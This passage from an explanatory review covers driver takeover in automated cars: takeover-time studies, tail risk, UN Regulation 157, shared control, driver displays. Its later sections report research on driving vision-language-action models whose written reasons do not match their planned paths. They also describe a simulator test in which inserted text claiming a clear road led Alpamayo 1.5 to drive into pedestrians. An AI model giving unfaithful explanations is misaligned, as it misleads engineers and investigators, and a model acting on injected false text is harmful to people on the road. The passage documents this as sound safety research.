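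*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that researchers define takeover time in two ways. Some measure it to the first physical sign of readiness, such as a hand on the wheel. Others measure it to the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed past 10 percent. The choice matters because the time drivers need to understand the scene varies greatly between situations, while the time they need to get their hands back on the wheel hardly changes, probably because the movement is largely a reflex.

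In several experiments, drivers with little time or a demanding task responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a safe takeover is only weakly related to whether drivers have their hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, the two things driver monitoring usually checks.

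Researchers also judge the quality of a takeover by measures such as how hard the car brakes, how far it strays from its lane and how close it comes to a collision. These measures can conflict. Braking abruptly leaves a larger gap to the obstacle, which counts as a good result, but gives the driver behind less time to stop.

Takeover quality also depends on the hazard. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had people in a simulator take over when they met either a moving pedestrian or a crash blocking the road. The pedestrian led to longer and more variable manoeuvres. This difference was larger than the effect of having a conversation or doing a memory task, though neither task requires people to look away from the road or hold anything.

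### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest numerical summary. It includes studies of Level 2 or higher automation in which people had their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, then took over because of a request or a critical event. Each study had to report a mean or median time until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The researchers left out experiments in which a hazard and a request appeared at different moments, because nobody could tell which one the driver had responded to.

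The remaining 129 studies had 4,556 participants and reported 520 mean or median takeover times. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The shortest times came from people told to react to an obvious signal, and the longest from people who had a 60-second countdown. An average across such different tasks is a poor guide to takeover times in any particular car, so comparisons within the same study are more useful.

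| Comparison within the same study | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task* | 1.19 s slower |
| Visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | 0.29 s slower |
| Takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual-only request* | 1.41 s faster |
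| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |

The rows with an asterisk are based on five or fewer studies each. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 times to separate influences that tend to occur together. In a typical urgent case with an audible request, a visual task and nothing in the driver's hands, the model predicts a takeover time of 2.15 seconds. A handheld device raises this to 2.71 seconds, an increase of only 0.56 seconds. Both methods show that holding a device slows people down, but their estimates of the size of the effect differ.

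Drivers take over more slowly when they have a longer time budget, which is the time between the request and the moment when the system reaches its limit or a collision occurs. In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, the mean takeover time rose from 2.07 to 3.47 seconds when researchers extended the budget from 3 to 11 seconds. Drivers who don't need to hurry check the mirrors or adjust their seat first, so a longer takeover time can be a sign of a better takeover. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age, even though simple reactions slow as people get older, and they suggest that motivation may also explain this. Older drivers may be more cautious and take over promptly when they could have waited.

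Drivers in laboratory studies get practice, which makes their takeovers look better than an owner's first real one. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, so many of the takeover times come from drivers who had recently taken over and expected to do so again. An owner might receive the first urgent request after months of uneventful driving. In a 1958 experiment on keeping a model aircraft level, people who had not practised for one or two years recovered most of their skill in about 15 minutes, but a driver has only seconds to take over.

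Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't be hurt, which may make them slower to respond, though they also know that researchers are watching. Zhang and colleagues think the direction of the effects is more reliable than the exact number of seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four companies testing real cars. But test drivers are usually trained and already watching the road, so that figure may be no better than the simulator results as a guide to how quickly someone reading a phone would take over.

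### Why the slowest drivers matter

Average takeover times also don't show the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Most people in takeover studies respond fairly quickly, but a few take much longer. In a 2017 study of takeovers that weren't urgent, Eriksson and Stanton reported times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) recounts Eriksson and Stanton's argument that researchers should publish the whole distribution.

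A lognormal distribution has this shape. It assumes that the logarithm of the takeover time follows a bell curve. If the times have mean $m$ and standard deviation $d$, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their logarithms are:

$$\sigma^2 = \ln\left(1 + \frac{d^2}{m^2}\right), \qquad \mu = \ln m - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

The share of drivers who take longer than $t$ seconds is then:

$$P(T > t) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

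Here $\Phi$ is the standard bell curve's cumulative probability. Take an invented group with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds. This gives $\sigma \approx 0.61$ and $\mu \approx 0.91$, and the following results at 120 km/h:

| Time since the request | Distance travelled | Drivers who have not yet acted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 100 m | 38% |
| 5 s | 167 m | 13% |
| 7 s | 233 m | 4.5% |
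| 10 s | 333 m | 1.1% |
| 15 s | 500 m | 0.16% |

If a designer allowed 3 seconds because that is the mean, 38 percent of these drivers would not have enough time even to begin taking over. With 7 seconds, a common limit in experiments, 4.5 percent still would not. At that rate, if a fleet issued a million such requests a year, drivers would fail to act in time on 45,000 of them.

Those 4.5 percent include only the drivers who do nothing within the time budget. Suppose an obstacle is 233 metres ahead when the request sounds, and the car keeps its speed until the driver brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. Stopping takes 79 metres, so the driver has to start braking within 4.6 seconds. About 16 percent of the invented group would start too late. Some of them could steer around the obstacle, but only if the next lane were clear.

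A modest increase in the mean takeover time can also greatly increase the share of drivers who take over slowly. Zhang and colleagues found that studies with longer mean times usually had a wider spread. If a handheld phone adds 1.33 seconds to the mean and the spread grows in proportion, the share of drivers who take more than 7 seconds rises from 4.5 percent to about 14 percent.

Real distributions may have an even larger share of very slow drivers than this one, because some drivers are asleep and may not respond at all. Many published averages exclude drivers who never reacted, which makes the results look better. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to decide what time budget is safe.

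Experimenters' recommended time budgets vary widely, from 5 seconds at 72 km/h to 15 seconds at 60 km/h in a list compiled by Liang and colleagues. The studies tested different people and situations, and judged success differently. On average, the suggested budgets left about 6 seconds after the driver's first action, more than twice the takeover time itself. Liang and colleagues recommend that cars predict how long the current driver will need and add a buffer for the manoeuvre. A car can adapt its request in this way only if it detects the problem in advance. They think very long budgets also have a drawback, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm.

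### When no request comes

In a silent failure there is no request, and there may be no other obvious moment at which to start the clock.

The 0.58-second benefit of a request in Zhang and colleagues' comparison probably understates how much harder a silent failure is to handle. Drivers who received no request still had a critical event to respond to, which can be conspicuous, and an average takeover time excludes any driver who never noticed it. Also, only 34 of the 520 takeover times came from conditions without a request.

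Experiments that stage silent failures are much less common. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, describe a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and others in which the automation stopped working without warning just before a curve. Every participant who had been letting the automation steer left the road, while those who had been sharing the steering with it, through forces on the wheel, stayed in their lane.

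Geometry helps explain this result. A car that goes straight on at the start of a curve of radius $R$ moves away from its proper line by roughly:

$$y \approx \frac{(vt)^2}{2R}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is the time since the curve began. A car in the middle of a typical motorway lane has about 0.9 metres to spare on each side. On a curve with a radius of 1,000 metres, it uses this up after 42 metres, which takes 1.3 seconds at 120 km/h. That is less than half the average takeover time in the 129 studies. The experiment shows how dangerous a silent failure can be, but it tested a complete failure at an especially bad moment. On a straight road, the same drivers might have had several more seconds to respond.

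Experience with the system also affects how drivers take over. In a 2018 experiment by Radlmayr and others, people whose automation had always worked let the car get closer to a collision than people whose automation had worked half the time, and did worse than people driving manually. De Winter and colleagues suggest that these drivers braked late because they expected the car to deal with the hazard. Victor and colleagues explained the crashes in their test-track study the same way. A takeover time measured from the moment the hazard appears can therefore include time when drivers have seen it but don't yet think they need to act.

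### 16,446 takeovers on the road

Wang and Zhou have published a much larger dataset of takeovers from ordinary driving, with 16,446 clips from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. Each 20-second clip is centred on the moment when the driver assistance disengaged, and combines a view of the road with records of speed, steering, pedals and the state of the system.

Many drivers take over because they want to turn or stop at a red light. Wang and Zhou removed those cases and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle. When drivers braked or steered, they started before the system disengaged in 65.6 percent of cases. The median lead was 0.08 seconds. This is partly because pressing the brake often switches the system off. So even if a log shows the automation as active at a given instant, the driver may already have responded.

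In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 percent of these, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

This doesn't necessarily mean that drivers reacted badly. Wang and Zhou give the rate at which time to collision changes:

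$$\frac{d\,\text{TTC}}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

If a driver's car is 40 metres behind another vehicle and closing at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 4 seconds. It falls by one second every second if neither vehicle changes speed. It starts to rise only when the car's deceleration exceeds that of the vehicle ahead by more than $c^2/s$, where $c$ is the closing speed and $s$ is the gap. In this example, that threshold is 2.5 m/s². Even if the driver brakes promptly, the time to collision still falls at first while the braking force builds up.

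All 2,031 cars were still closing on the vehicle ahead when the count began, so this choice of cases makes a fall likely. Among all 3,827 cases with usable measurements before and after, including those where the gap was no longer closing, the figure was 62.5 percent. The danger doesn't end when the system hands over, and Wang and Zhou suggest that collision-avoidance systems should keep assessing whether the driver's braking is sufficient during those first seconds.

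They also reviewed 749 cases selected for small safety margins, unusual movement or a strong response by the driver. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of these, that vehicle was missing from the recorded sensor data, appeared late or didn't match the video. Some may be silent failures that the driver caught, but the recordings don't show which component was at fault, and the carmaker's own system may have had better data than was recorded.

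The drivers were not a random sample. The recordings came from the researchers' own drives around Tampa, Florida, and from volunteers who use openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to their cars. People who install it are likely to know more about automation than the average buyer. Openpilot was driving in about a third of the clips and the carmaker's system in the rest, and these systems brake and disengage differently. The analysis has no matching set of manual drives, so it can't show whether people lose more margin after a takeover than when they approach slower traffic without automation. Every clip contains a disengagement, so the dataset leaves out drivers who should have taken over but never did.

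### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The main international rule for Level 3 systems is UN Regulation 157, which came into force on January 22, 2021. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorway-type roads without the person watching. At first it allowed them to drive at up to 60 km/h in a single lane, according to the Dutch vehicle authority RDW's page *ALKS*. It now permits lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h, an extension that GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* dates to January 4, 2023.

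When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a takeover request. The car must then suspend anything unrelated to driving on its built-in displays, according to the copy of the regulation on MarkLines, an industry information service. This immediately removes one distraction but not a phone in the driver's hand, and handheld devices caused one of the longest delays in the experiments.

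Drivers of Level 3 cars get at least 10 seconds to take over, according to *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025). The car has to keep driving safely during that time, in which it covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. A faster car therefore has to detect problems much further ahead or deal with them without the driver. Hua and colleagues think 10 seconds is often sufficient for someone doing an undemanding task, but may be too short for someone deeply absorbed or facing a complicated scene.

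If the driver doesn't respond, the car carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop. Before its withdrawal, Mercedes's Drive Pilot showed red lights, tightened the seat belt and sounded a chime. After 10 seconds without a response, it switched on the hazard lights, stopped in its lane and contacted the emergency services. BMW's system also stopped in its lane. Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot, which went on sale in Japan in 2021, could instead move to the outermost lane or the hard shoulder.

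This requirement changes what happens to the slowest drivers. In the invented group above, 1.1 percent would not act within 10 seconds. If a Level 2 car fails silently, these drivers may hit whatever is ahead, whereas a Level 3 car that has recognised the problem should stop with its hazard lights on. A car stopped on a motorway can still be hit from behind, as happened to two Tesla drivers in October 2025. Slowing gradually gives following traffic more time to react. Braking from 130 km/h at 3 m/s², for example, takes 12 seconds and 217 metres. Where there is a hard shoulder, being able to reach it is a real advantage.

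The regulation also lets the driver override the system at any time. This is sensible if the car is making a mistake, but a driver startled by the alarm can also take control from a system that was still handling the situation. The minimal risk manoeuvre provides protection when a driver doesn't respond, but it helps less when a driver responds too quickly and badly.

### Should the driver keep steering?

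Most research on takeovers assumes traded control, in which either the person or the automation drives. In shared control, both drive at once. The best-known form in cars is haptic shared control, where the automation pushes gently on the steering wheel and the driver feels the push and can follow or resist it. Some lane-keeping assistance already works this way. Since the driver never stops steering, there is no abrupt handover.

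In a debate published by De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, Abbink favours shared control over traded control for as long as drivers are responsible for catching the automation's mistakes. With shared control, a driver can feel through the wheel what the automation is about to do and correct it without switching it off. Abbink cites the silent failure before the curve, where the drivers who stayed on the road were those already steering. He thinks traded control works in airliners because pilots have extensive training and usually more time.

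De Winter replies that shared control keeps human error in the system and brings little benefit. In one simulator study, drivers stayed an average of 7.4 centimetres from the centre of a narrow lane with shared control and 8.7 centimetres without it. With shared control, they also drove faster, at 113 instead of 106 km/h, which could cancel the benefit. If the driver wants to change lanes and the automation doesn't, the two push against each other. Drivers who find this annoying may turn the system off.

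His strongest evidence comes from a 2020 simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and others on emergency steering around a pedestrian. The automation either steered correctly, did nothing, or steered into oncoming traffic. With traded control the steering wheel was disconnected, so drivers could not interfere with the automation's manoeuvre, whether it was right or wrong. With shared control some drivers collided even when the automation was right, because they still had to steer correctly themselves. When the automation did nothing or steered the wrong way, more drivers crashed under traded control than under shared control.

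De Winter uses these results to estimate collisions for automation that responds correctly in 99 percent of emergencies and steers into traffic in the other 1 percent. Per 1,000 emergencies, he estimates 10 collisions with traded control, 55 with strong shared guidance and 228 with weak shared guidance. He assumed the 99 percent figure, and nobody knows the real one for cars on the road. Abbink also objects to including last-moment manoeuvres at all. He accepts that automation should handle emergencies that are too fast for people, as automatic braking does, but he argues for shared control in the ordinary driving before them.

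Petermeijer thinks traded and shared control suit different roads. On a motorway with clear markings, automation is reliable and can often request a takeover early, which favours traded control. In a city, nobody knows in advance how much time the driver will have, so the driver should share control or at least keep both hands near the wheel. Petermeijer and others compared the two approaches on a test track, using the same automation to steer a car uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Those with shared control had to push against the wheel, but they preferred this.

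This compromise fits the evidence better than either side's general claim, but most of that evidence comes from simulators, and even Petermeijer sees little proof that physical involvement keeps drivers mentally engaged. Shared control also can't replace Level 3, which appeals to drivers because it lets them look away.

Many of the Level 2 systems now spreading into cities use traded control, steering by themselves until the driver intervenes. Petermeijer thinks traded control is least suitable there. Carmakers could adopt one part of shared control, without redesigning the rest of the system, by letting drivers correct the steering without switching off the automation. Systems from several other carmakers that NHTSA compared with Tesla's Autopilot already allowed this.

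## Does showing or explaining the system's decisions help?

Drivers might supervise a car better if they could see what it has detected and what it is about to do. This is hard to show because learned systems are opaque, meaning that it is difficult to tell, from inside or outside the system, why it did something or what it will do next. How much opacity matters depends on who needs the information. A driver has to predict the next few seconds well enough to decide whether to brake. An engineer can spend weeks finding and fixing the cause of a fault, while an investigator has to reconstruct a single crash from whatever the car recorded. Information that helps one of them may be useless to the others. For example, a coloured box around a pedestrian can help a driver, but it won't help an engineer find out why the network missed the previous pedestrian.

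### The truck that the car did not register

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on hit the side of a semitrailer as the truck turned left across the car's lanes on a divided highway near Williston, Florida. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver, Joshua Brown, died. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car was doing 74 mph and neither Brown nor the software braked. The two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, during which the car detected force on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

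Tesla gave the investigators the car's data on 53 variables for the 42 hours before the crash, including speed, steering angle and the distance to any vehicle ahead. Nothing in the data indicated that the software had identified the truck. The camera images that investigators recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event. No commercial tool could read the data, so NTSB had to rely on Tesla and its software to retrieve and interpret them. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes an NTSB staff member who said at a meeting in September 2017 that the data showed the car had not detected the truck, but "it was not sufficient to let us know why".

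Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing traffic, and in NHTSA's track tests neither a Model S nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path. The Tesla could brake for an object it couldn't classify, but only if the camera and the radar both detected it. So perhaps only one of them detected the trailer, or perhaps neither did. An engineer would need to know which of these happened, but investigators could not tell from the records.

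In Tempe two years later, the log in Uber's test car let investigators find the rule at fault. How much investigators can learn therefore depends partly on what the manufacturer chose to record. Knowing about a weakness also doesn't remove it. In March 2019, another Tesla with Autopilot engaged struck a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

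### What a display can show

A driver needs to spot the system's mistakes as they happen, without waiting for an investigation. Designers could show several kinds of information on a screen or project it onto the windscreen, but each kind can reveal some mistakes while hiding others.

| Display | Mistake it could reveal | Mistake it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes around detected objects | A pedestrian with no box | A pedestrian with a box whom the planned path ignores |
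| A line showing the planned path | A line that runs through a pedestrian | A safe-looking line that changes a moment later |
| The system's confidence | A doubtful label | A confident mistake, or an object with no label at all |
| Reasons in words | A reason that doesn't fit the scene | A sensible reason that has little to do with the path |

Showing the system's confidence, which seems the most direct way to tell drivers when to worry, helps only if that confidence is well calibrated and the system has detected the object at all. It is therefore least useful in failures that the system does not detect, which is when a driver most needs a warning. It could still help in fog or at a confusing junction, if the software detects that it is performing poorly.

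Words have a different drawback: they take time to read or hear. A driver reading four words a second needs nearly three seconds for the on-screen message "Slowing because a pedestrian may step out from behind the van", and a car at 50 km/h travels 38 metres in that time. A spoken message leaves the eyes free but usually takes even longer. Written reasons seem better suited to a passenger who wonders why the car stopped, or to an engineer reading a log.

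### Six silent failures in a simulator

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether displaying detected objects and the car's planned path helps drivers during silent failures. The 48 participants, aged 23 to 42 and already familiar with driver assistance, drove in a moving simulator with a simulated windscreen display. One group had no added display. A second saw coloured boxes and labels on the objects the car had detected. A third saw a green line showing where the car planned to go over the next 3 to 5 seconds, with a shaded area for its stopping margin. The fourth saw both. Half of each group drove by day and half at night, so each combination had only six people. The researchers left numerical confidence scores off the boxes to avoid overloading drivers, so the experiment didn't test whether such scores would help.

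Each driver met six failures on one loop through a simulated town. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as roadworks or a parked car that pulled out, and in the other three it was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind an advertising board. The car gave no takeover request. If the driver had a display, it showed the failure by leaving out the box around the hazard, by drawing the car's path through the hazard, or both. Drivers could take over by turning the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressing the brake past 10 percent. After each failure, they rated their situation awareness, how safe they had felt and how much they trusted the system.

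| Display | Awareness, compared with no display | Trust, compared with no display |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.61 points higher | No clear difference |
| Planned path | No clear difference | 15.5 points higher |
| Both | No clear difference | 20.8 points higher |

The awareness ratings averaged 5.2 and went no higher than 7, while trust scores ranged from 0 to 91. The boxes helped awareness most, and displays that included the planned path helped trust most. Drivers who saw both the boxes and the planned path rated their awareness 0.45 points lower than those who saw only the boxes, perhaps because there was too much to look at.

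This difference matters because a supervisor who trusts a car more has less reason to check it. Drivers gave their ratings after a failure, so the path display raised trust in a car that had just headed for a hazard. In the test-track study by Victor and colleagues, the people who looked at the obstacle and still hit it had all reported high trust. A display that raises trust without raising awareness could lead more drivers to do the same. Higher trust isn't always a bad sign, though, because a driver may reasonably prefer a car that shows what it is about to do, and someone who distrusts the car entirely may switch off features that would have prevented a crash.

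None of the displays had a statistically clear direct effect on whether people took over. Lighting and visibility mattered far more. In the study's model, the odds of taking over were about 15 times higher by day than at night, and about nine times higher when the hazard was visible from the start. Drivers also took over about a second earlier when they could see the hazard.

Wang and colleagues did find an indirect effect, through awareness. They estimated how much each display raised awareness, $a$, and how strongly awareness went with taking over, $b$, and multiplied the two. For the boxes this gives:

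$$a \times b = 0.840 \times 0.512 \approx 0.43$$

The effects are measured on the model's own scale, so only their signs and relative sizes mean much. The indirect effect was 0.33 for the planned path and 0.21 for both displays together, and chance alone is unlikely to explain any of the three. But a display's total effect also includes its direct effect, which covers everything it does by other routes. The direct effect was close to zero for the boxes but −0.34 for the planned path, which almost exactly cancels the path's indirect benefit. The uncertainty range around −0.34 includes zero, so the result doesn't prove that the path display did harm, but it gives no reason to think that it helped.

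The link between awareness and takeover is also weaker evidence than it looks, because awareness wasn't assigned at random as the displays were. Drivers rated their own awareness after the event, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian will probably remember having been alert. Brain recordings offered some support, since drivers who reported higher awareness also showed a change in brain activity associated with visual attention, but the relationship was weak.

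The takeover results have other limitations. With 12 drivers per display, the study had only a 43 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. Its summary of takeovers covers 218 events, although 48 drivers with six failures each should give 288. Drivers took over in 186 of these events and did not in the other 32. The paper's statistics also put awareness 0.25 points lower at night, but its discussion describes it as higher.

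A takeover counted as successful may not have prevented a crash, because the simulator paused as soon as the driver acted and skipped the rest of the event. On average, drivers acted 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. At 50 km/h, a car travels 15 metres in that time, and it needs 14 metres to stop when braking hard at 7 m/s². A driver slightly slower than average would have had to steer around the hazard or hit it.

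### Can a driver notice a missing box in time?

The researchers wanted drivers to notice when a box was missing, but they did not measure whether anyone did. There is reason to doubt that they did, because a driver has to see a pedestrian before noticing that the pedestrian has no box, and an attentive driver who has seen someone in the road hardly needs the display. The boxes may instead have helped by keeping drivers' eyes on the road scene, which would explain the higher awareness ratings even if no one noticed a missing box.

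The time available also varies enormously. If a hazard is $d$ metres ahead of a car travelling at speed $v$, and the driver can brake at $r$, the time left to notice the problem and start braking is:

$$t = \frac{d}{v} - \frac{v}{2r}$$

At 50 km/h with hard braking of 7 m/s², the second term is about one second.

| First sign of trouble | Time to impact | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|---|
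| Roadworks in view with no box | 8 s | 7 s |
| Planned path reaches a hazard, 5-second line | 5 s | 4 s |
| Planned path reaches a hazard, 3-second line | 3 s | 2 s |
| Pedestrian steps out with no box | 2 s | 1 s |

Seven seconds is probably enough for a driver who is looking, but one second is less than half the time that Zhang and colleagues' model predicts for a typical urgent takeover. The driver also has to wait a moment before concluding that a box is missing, because even a working system needs time to detect someone and draw the box. When a hazard is hidden, the display may be reassuring until the last second, because it correctly marks the parked car but not the person behind it.

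A line through a pedestrian is easier to notice than a missing box because the line is visible. But the driver still has to judge whether the car will slow down before reaching the pedestrian, and a line showing the next 3 seconds of travel leaves slightly less time than a typical takeover needs. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen improved drivers' responses to silent failures, so a path display may work for some hazards.

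Drivers would also have to learn which omissions matter. Suppose a car passes 30 objects a minute and its display fails to draw a box around one in 1,000. A box would be missing about every half hour, nearly always from something harmless, such as a car parked well off the road. After a few weeks, the driver would see missing boxes as a quirk of the display.

### Why a written reason may not explain the action

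Vision-language-action models can output a reason in words along with the car's planned path, which seems to give engineers and investigators the explanation they lack. A model might produce the sentence "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" and then a path along which the car slows. People naturally assume that the sentence caused the path.

A system's written explanation need not have influenced the path it chose. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes designs that compute the text and the path as separate outputs from the same visual features. In these designs, deleting the text would leave the path unchanged. Developers have a practical reason to build models this way, since language models are slow.

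In other designs the model does use the text when it computes the path. If $x$ stands for the camera images, speed and other inputs, and $c$ for the written reason, the model chooses a path $a$ from the distribution $p(a \mid c, x)$. But training rewards a good path, and $x$ may already be enough to produce one. The model can then learn to ignore the text, so that:

$$p(a \mid c, x) \approx p(a \mid x)$$

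The car's recent movement makes such a shortcut easy, because a car that has been going straight at 50 km/h will usually be doing much the same three seconds later, whatever the reason.

The training text can add to the problem. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built a set of about 50,000 driving examples with reasoning written by GPT-4.1. They gave GPT-4.1 the path that the human driver went on to take and asked it to explain that path. A model trained on such examples learns to write plausible justifications, but it may not learn to use them when choosing a path. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the text or the inputs and seeing whether the path changes.

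### Tests of the models' reasons

Song and colleagues trained several versions of the same model, leaving out a different kind of information each time. They scored each version's three-second planned paths against recordings of human driving.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Cameras, written reasoning, and the car's speed, history and route | 92.6 |
| The same without written reasoning | 92.6 |
| Without written reasoning or cameras | 92.9 |
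| Cameras and written reasoning only | 54.6 |

A model with no view of the road scored as well as one with a view. When the researchers replaced the decision in the written reasoning with a contradictory one from another scene, the score fell by only 0.2 points. They also reversed the sideways movement in the car's recorded history, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The model's path reversed too, but in every sample they checked, the written reasoning still correctly supported the original direction.

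This is a serious problem for engineers, because someone reading the logs would find accurate remarks about traffic lights and lanes and reasonably conclude that the model was using them. The fault appeared only when the researchers removed information. However, a three-second plan is a lenient test because so little changes in that time, and models trained differently may depend more on visual input.

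Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found a similar gap in ORION, another driving model, which they tested in a simulator. Its stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched its driving in 74 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the situation. The text did affect the predicted path, but not because of its meaning. When the researchers took a piece of text that had made the car brake and inserted it at other moments, it shortened the path by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres.

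The same researchers got a very different result for Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1. On an empty road, inserting text about a car ahead made the model slow down, and it travelled 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. The researchers then placed a real obstacle in the simulation and kept inserting written claims that the road was clear. The model drove into a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and into one in the middle of the road in three of four, but it still stopped for a car blocking the lane. A model that acts on its written reasons can therefore also act on a wrong one. Nguyen and colleagues regard their measurements as upper limits, because NVIDIA had trained the model on real roads and the simulator's images probably weakened its vision.

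Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used recordings of real driving. They rewrote each model's stated decision, for example from left to right, and measured how far the path moved. From this they subtracted the movement that a harmless rewording caused. As a yardstick, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras:

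$$\text{relative effect} = \frac{\text{shift after changed meaning} - \text{shift after rewording}}{\text{shift with cameras blanked}}$$

For Alpamayo 1.5, reversing the decision had an effect of 0.64 metres out of 3.28, or 19 percent, the largest effect of changed meaning in any of the four models. For ORION, changing the meaning had no more effect than rewording, which is consistent with the scrambled-word test.

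The researchers also checked whether each model's path matched its stated direction. It did in 187 of 202 cases (93 percent) for AutoVLA on one set of recordings, but in only 71 of 155 (46 percent) for Alpamayo 1.5. The Alpamayo figure may exaggerate the mismatch, because the researchers judged direction by whether the path ended to the left or right, and a car that edges left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. But AutoVLA scored 89 percent by the same measure on the kind of recordings used for Alpamayo, so bends probably aren't the whole explanation.

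How useful AutoVLA's text is depends on who reads it. The direction it states predicts its path well, which is all a driver needs. But deleting the text changed the path more than reversing its meaning did, so an engineer who took the stated reason as the cause of a fault could spend weeks correcting the wrong thing. An investigator could make the same mistake with a logged sentence. Rerunning the same software version on the recorded sensor data, changing one input at a time, would give much stronger evidence. This is possible only if the manufacturer kept both the software and the data, and in the Florida crash there were no images to replay.

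### Using a mismatch as a warning

A disagreement between the system's stated reason and its path can be useful, because at least one of them is probably wrong. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand. In 50 of them the reason was unreliable, usually because it referred to something that wasn't there, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. Of the other 100, 26 had a path that didn't match the reason, so fewer than half of all the outputs had both a reliable reason and a matching path. The researchers chose cases to cover many kinds of scene and manoeuvre, and ordinary driving would contain far more of the routine lane keeping that the model explained best.

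Among the outputs with reliable reasons, 7 of the 26 paths that did not match the text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did. Yu and colleagues built an automatic check that compares the text with the path, and it worked better when they gave it the path's position relative to the lane. The check caught most of the unsafe mismatches but also raised many false alarms. Engineers sorting through recordings can tolerate false alarms better than a driver can.

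Another approach is to train models to follow what they write. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a planner trained on about 100,000 driving scenarios, with rewards for an accurate path, reasoning that matches the action, and the right format. Gemini, another AI model, then helped grade the faithfulness of the result, so the evidence depends partly on how well one model can judge another. If the training works, the planner also becomes more likely to act on false reasoning, as Alpamayo 1.5 did in the simulator when false text about a clear road led it to hit a pedestrian.

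### When an update changes the car

Most drivers learn what their car will do by watching it, with or without a display. An owner who has seen it handle the same roundabout correctly 300 times has good reason to expect it to do so again. An update can make that experience out of date without the owner knowing.

Even a simple safety improvement can make drivers' habits outdated. On September 23, 2016, four months after the Florida crash, Tesla changed Autopilot's warnings across its fleet. NTSB reports that above 45 mph, the old version had waited between one and five minutes before telling a driver to hold the wheel. The new one waited three minutes behind another vehicle and two on an open road. After three warnings, a driver also lost Autosteer for an hour or until restarting the car. The changes were sensible, but a driver who had learned to touch the wheel every four minutes would now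 do so too late to avoid a warning.

In that case the driver gets a warning and can adjust, but the driver gets no warning of a change in how the car handles a junction. To measure the effect, researchers could ask owners to predict what their car will do in a set of filmed situations, update half of the cars, and ask again a month later. If the owners with new software gave the same answers as before while their cars behaved differently, the difference between their predictions and the cars' behavior would show how outdated their expectations had become.

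Explanations can also change with an update. In simulator tests by Nguyen and colleagues, inserted text had three to five times less effect on Alpamayo-R1 than on version 1.5. An engineer who had worked out how much to trust the older model's reasons would have to test the newer one from the beginning, and a driver can't run such tests. Release notes can include a new warning time, but not every junction where a retrained network will behave differently, because the developer hasn't tested them all.

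## Does removing the driver remove the problem?

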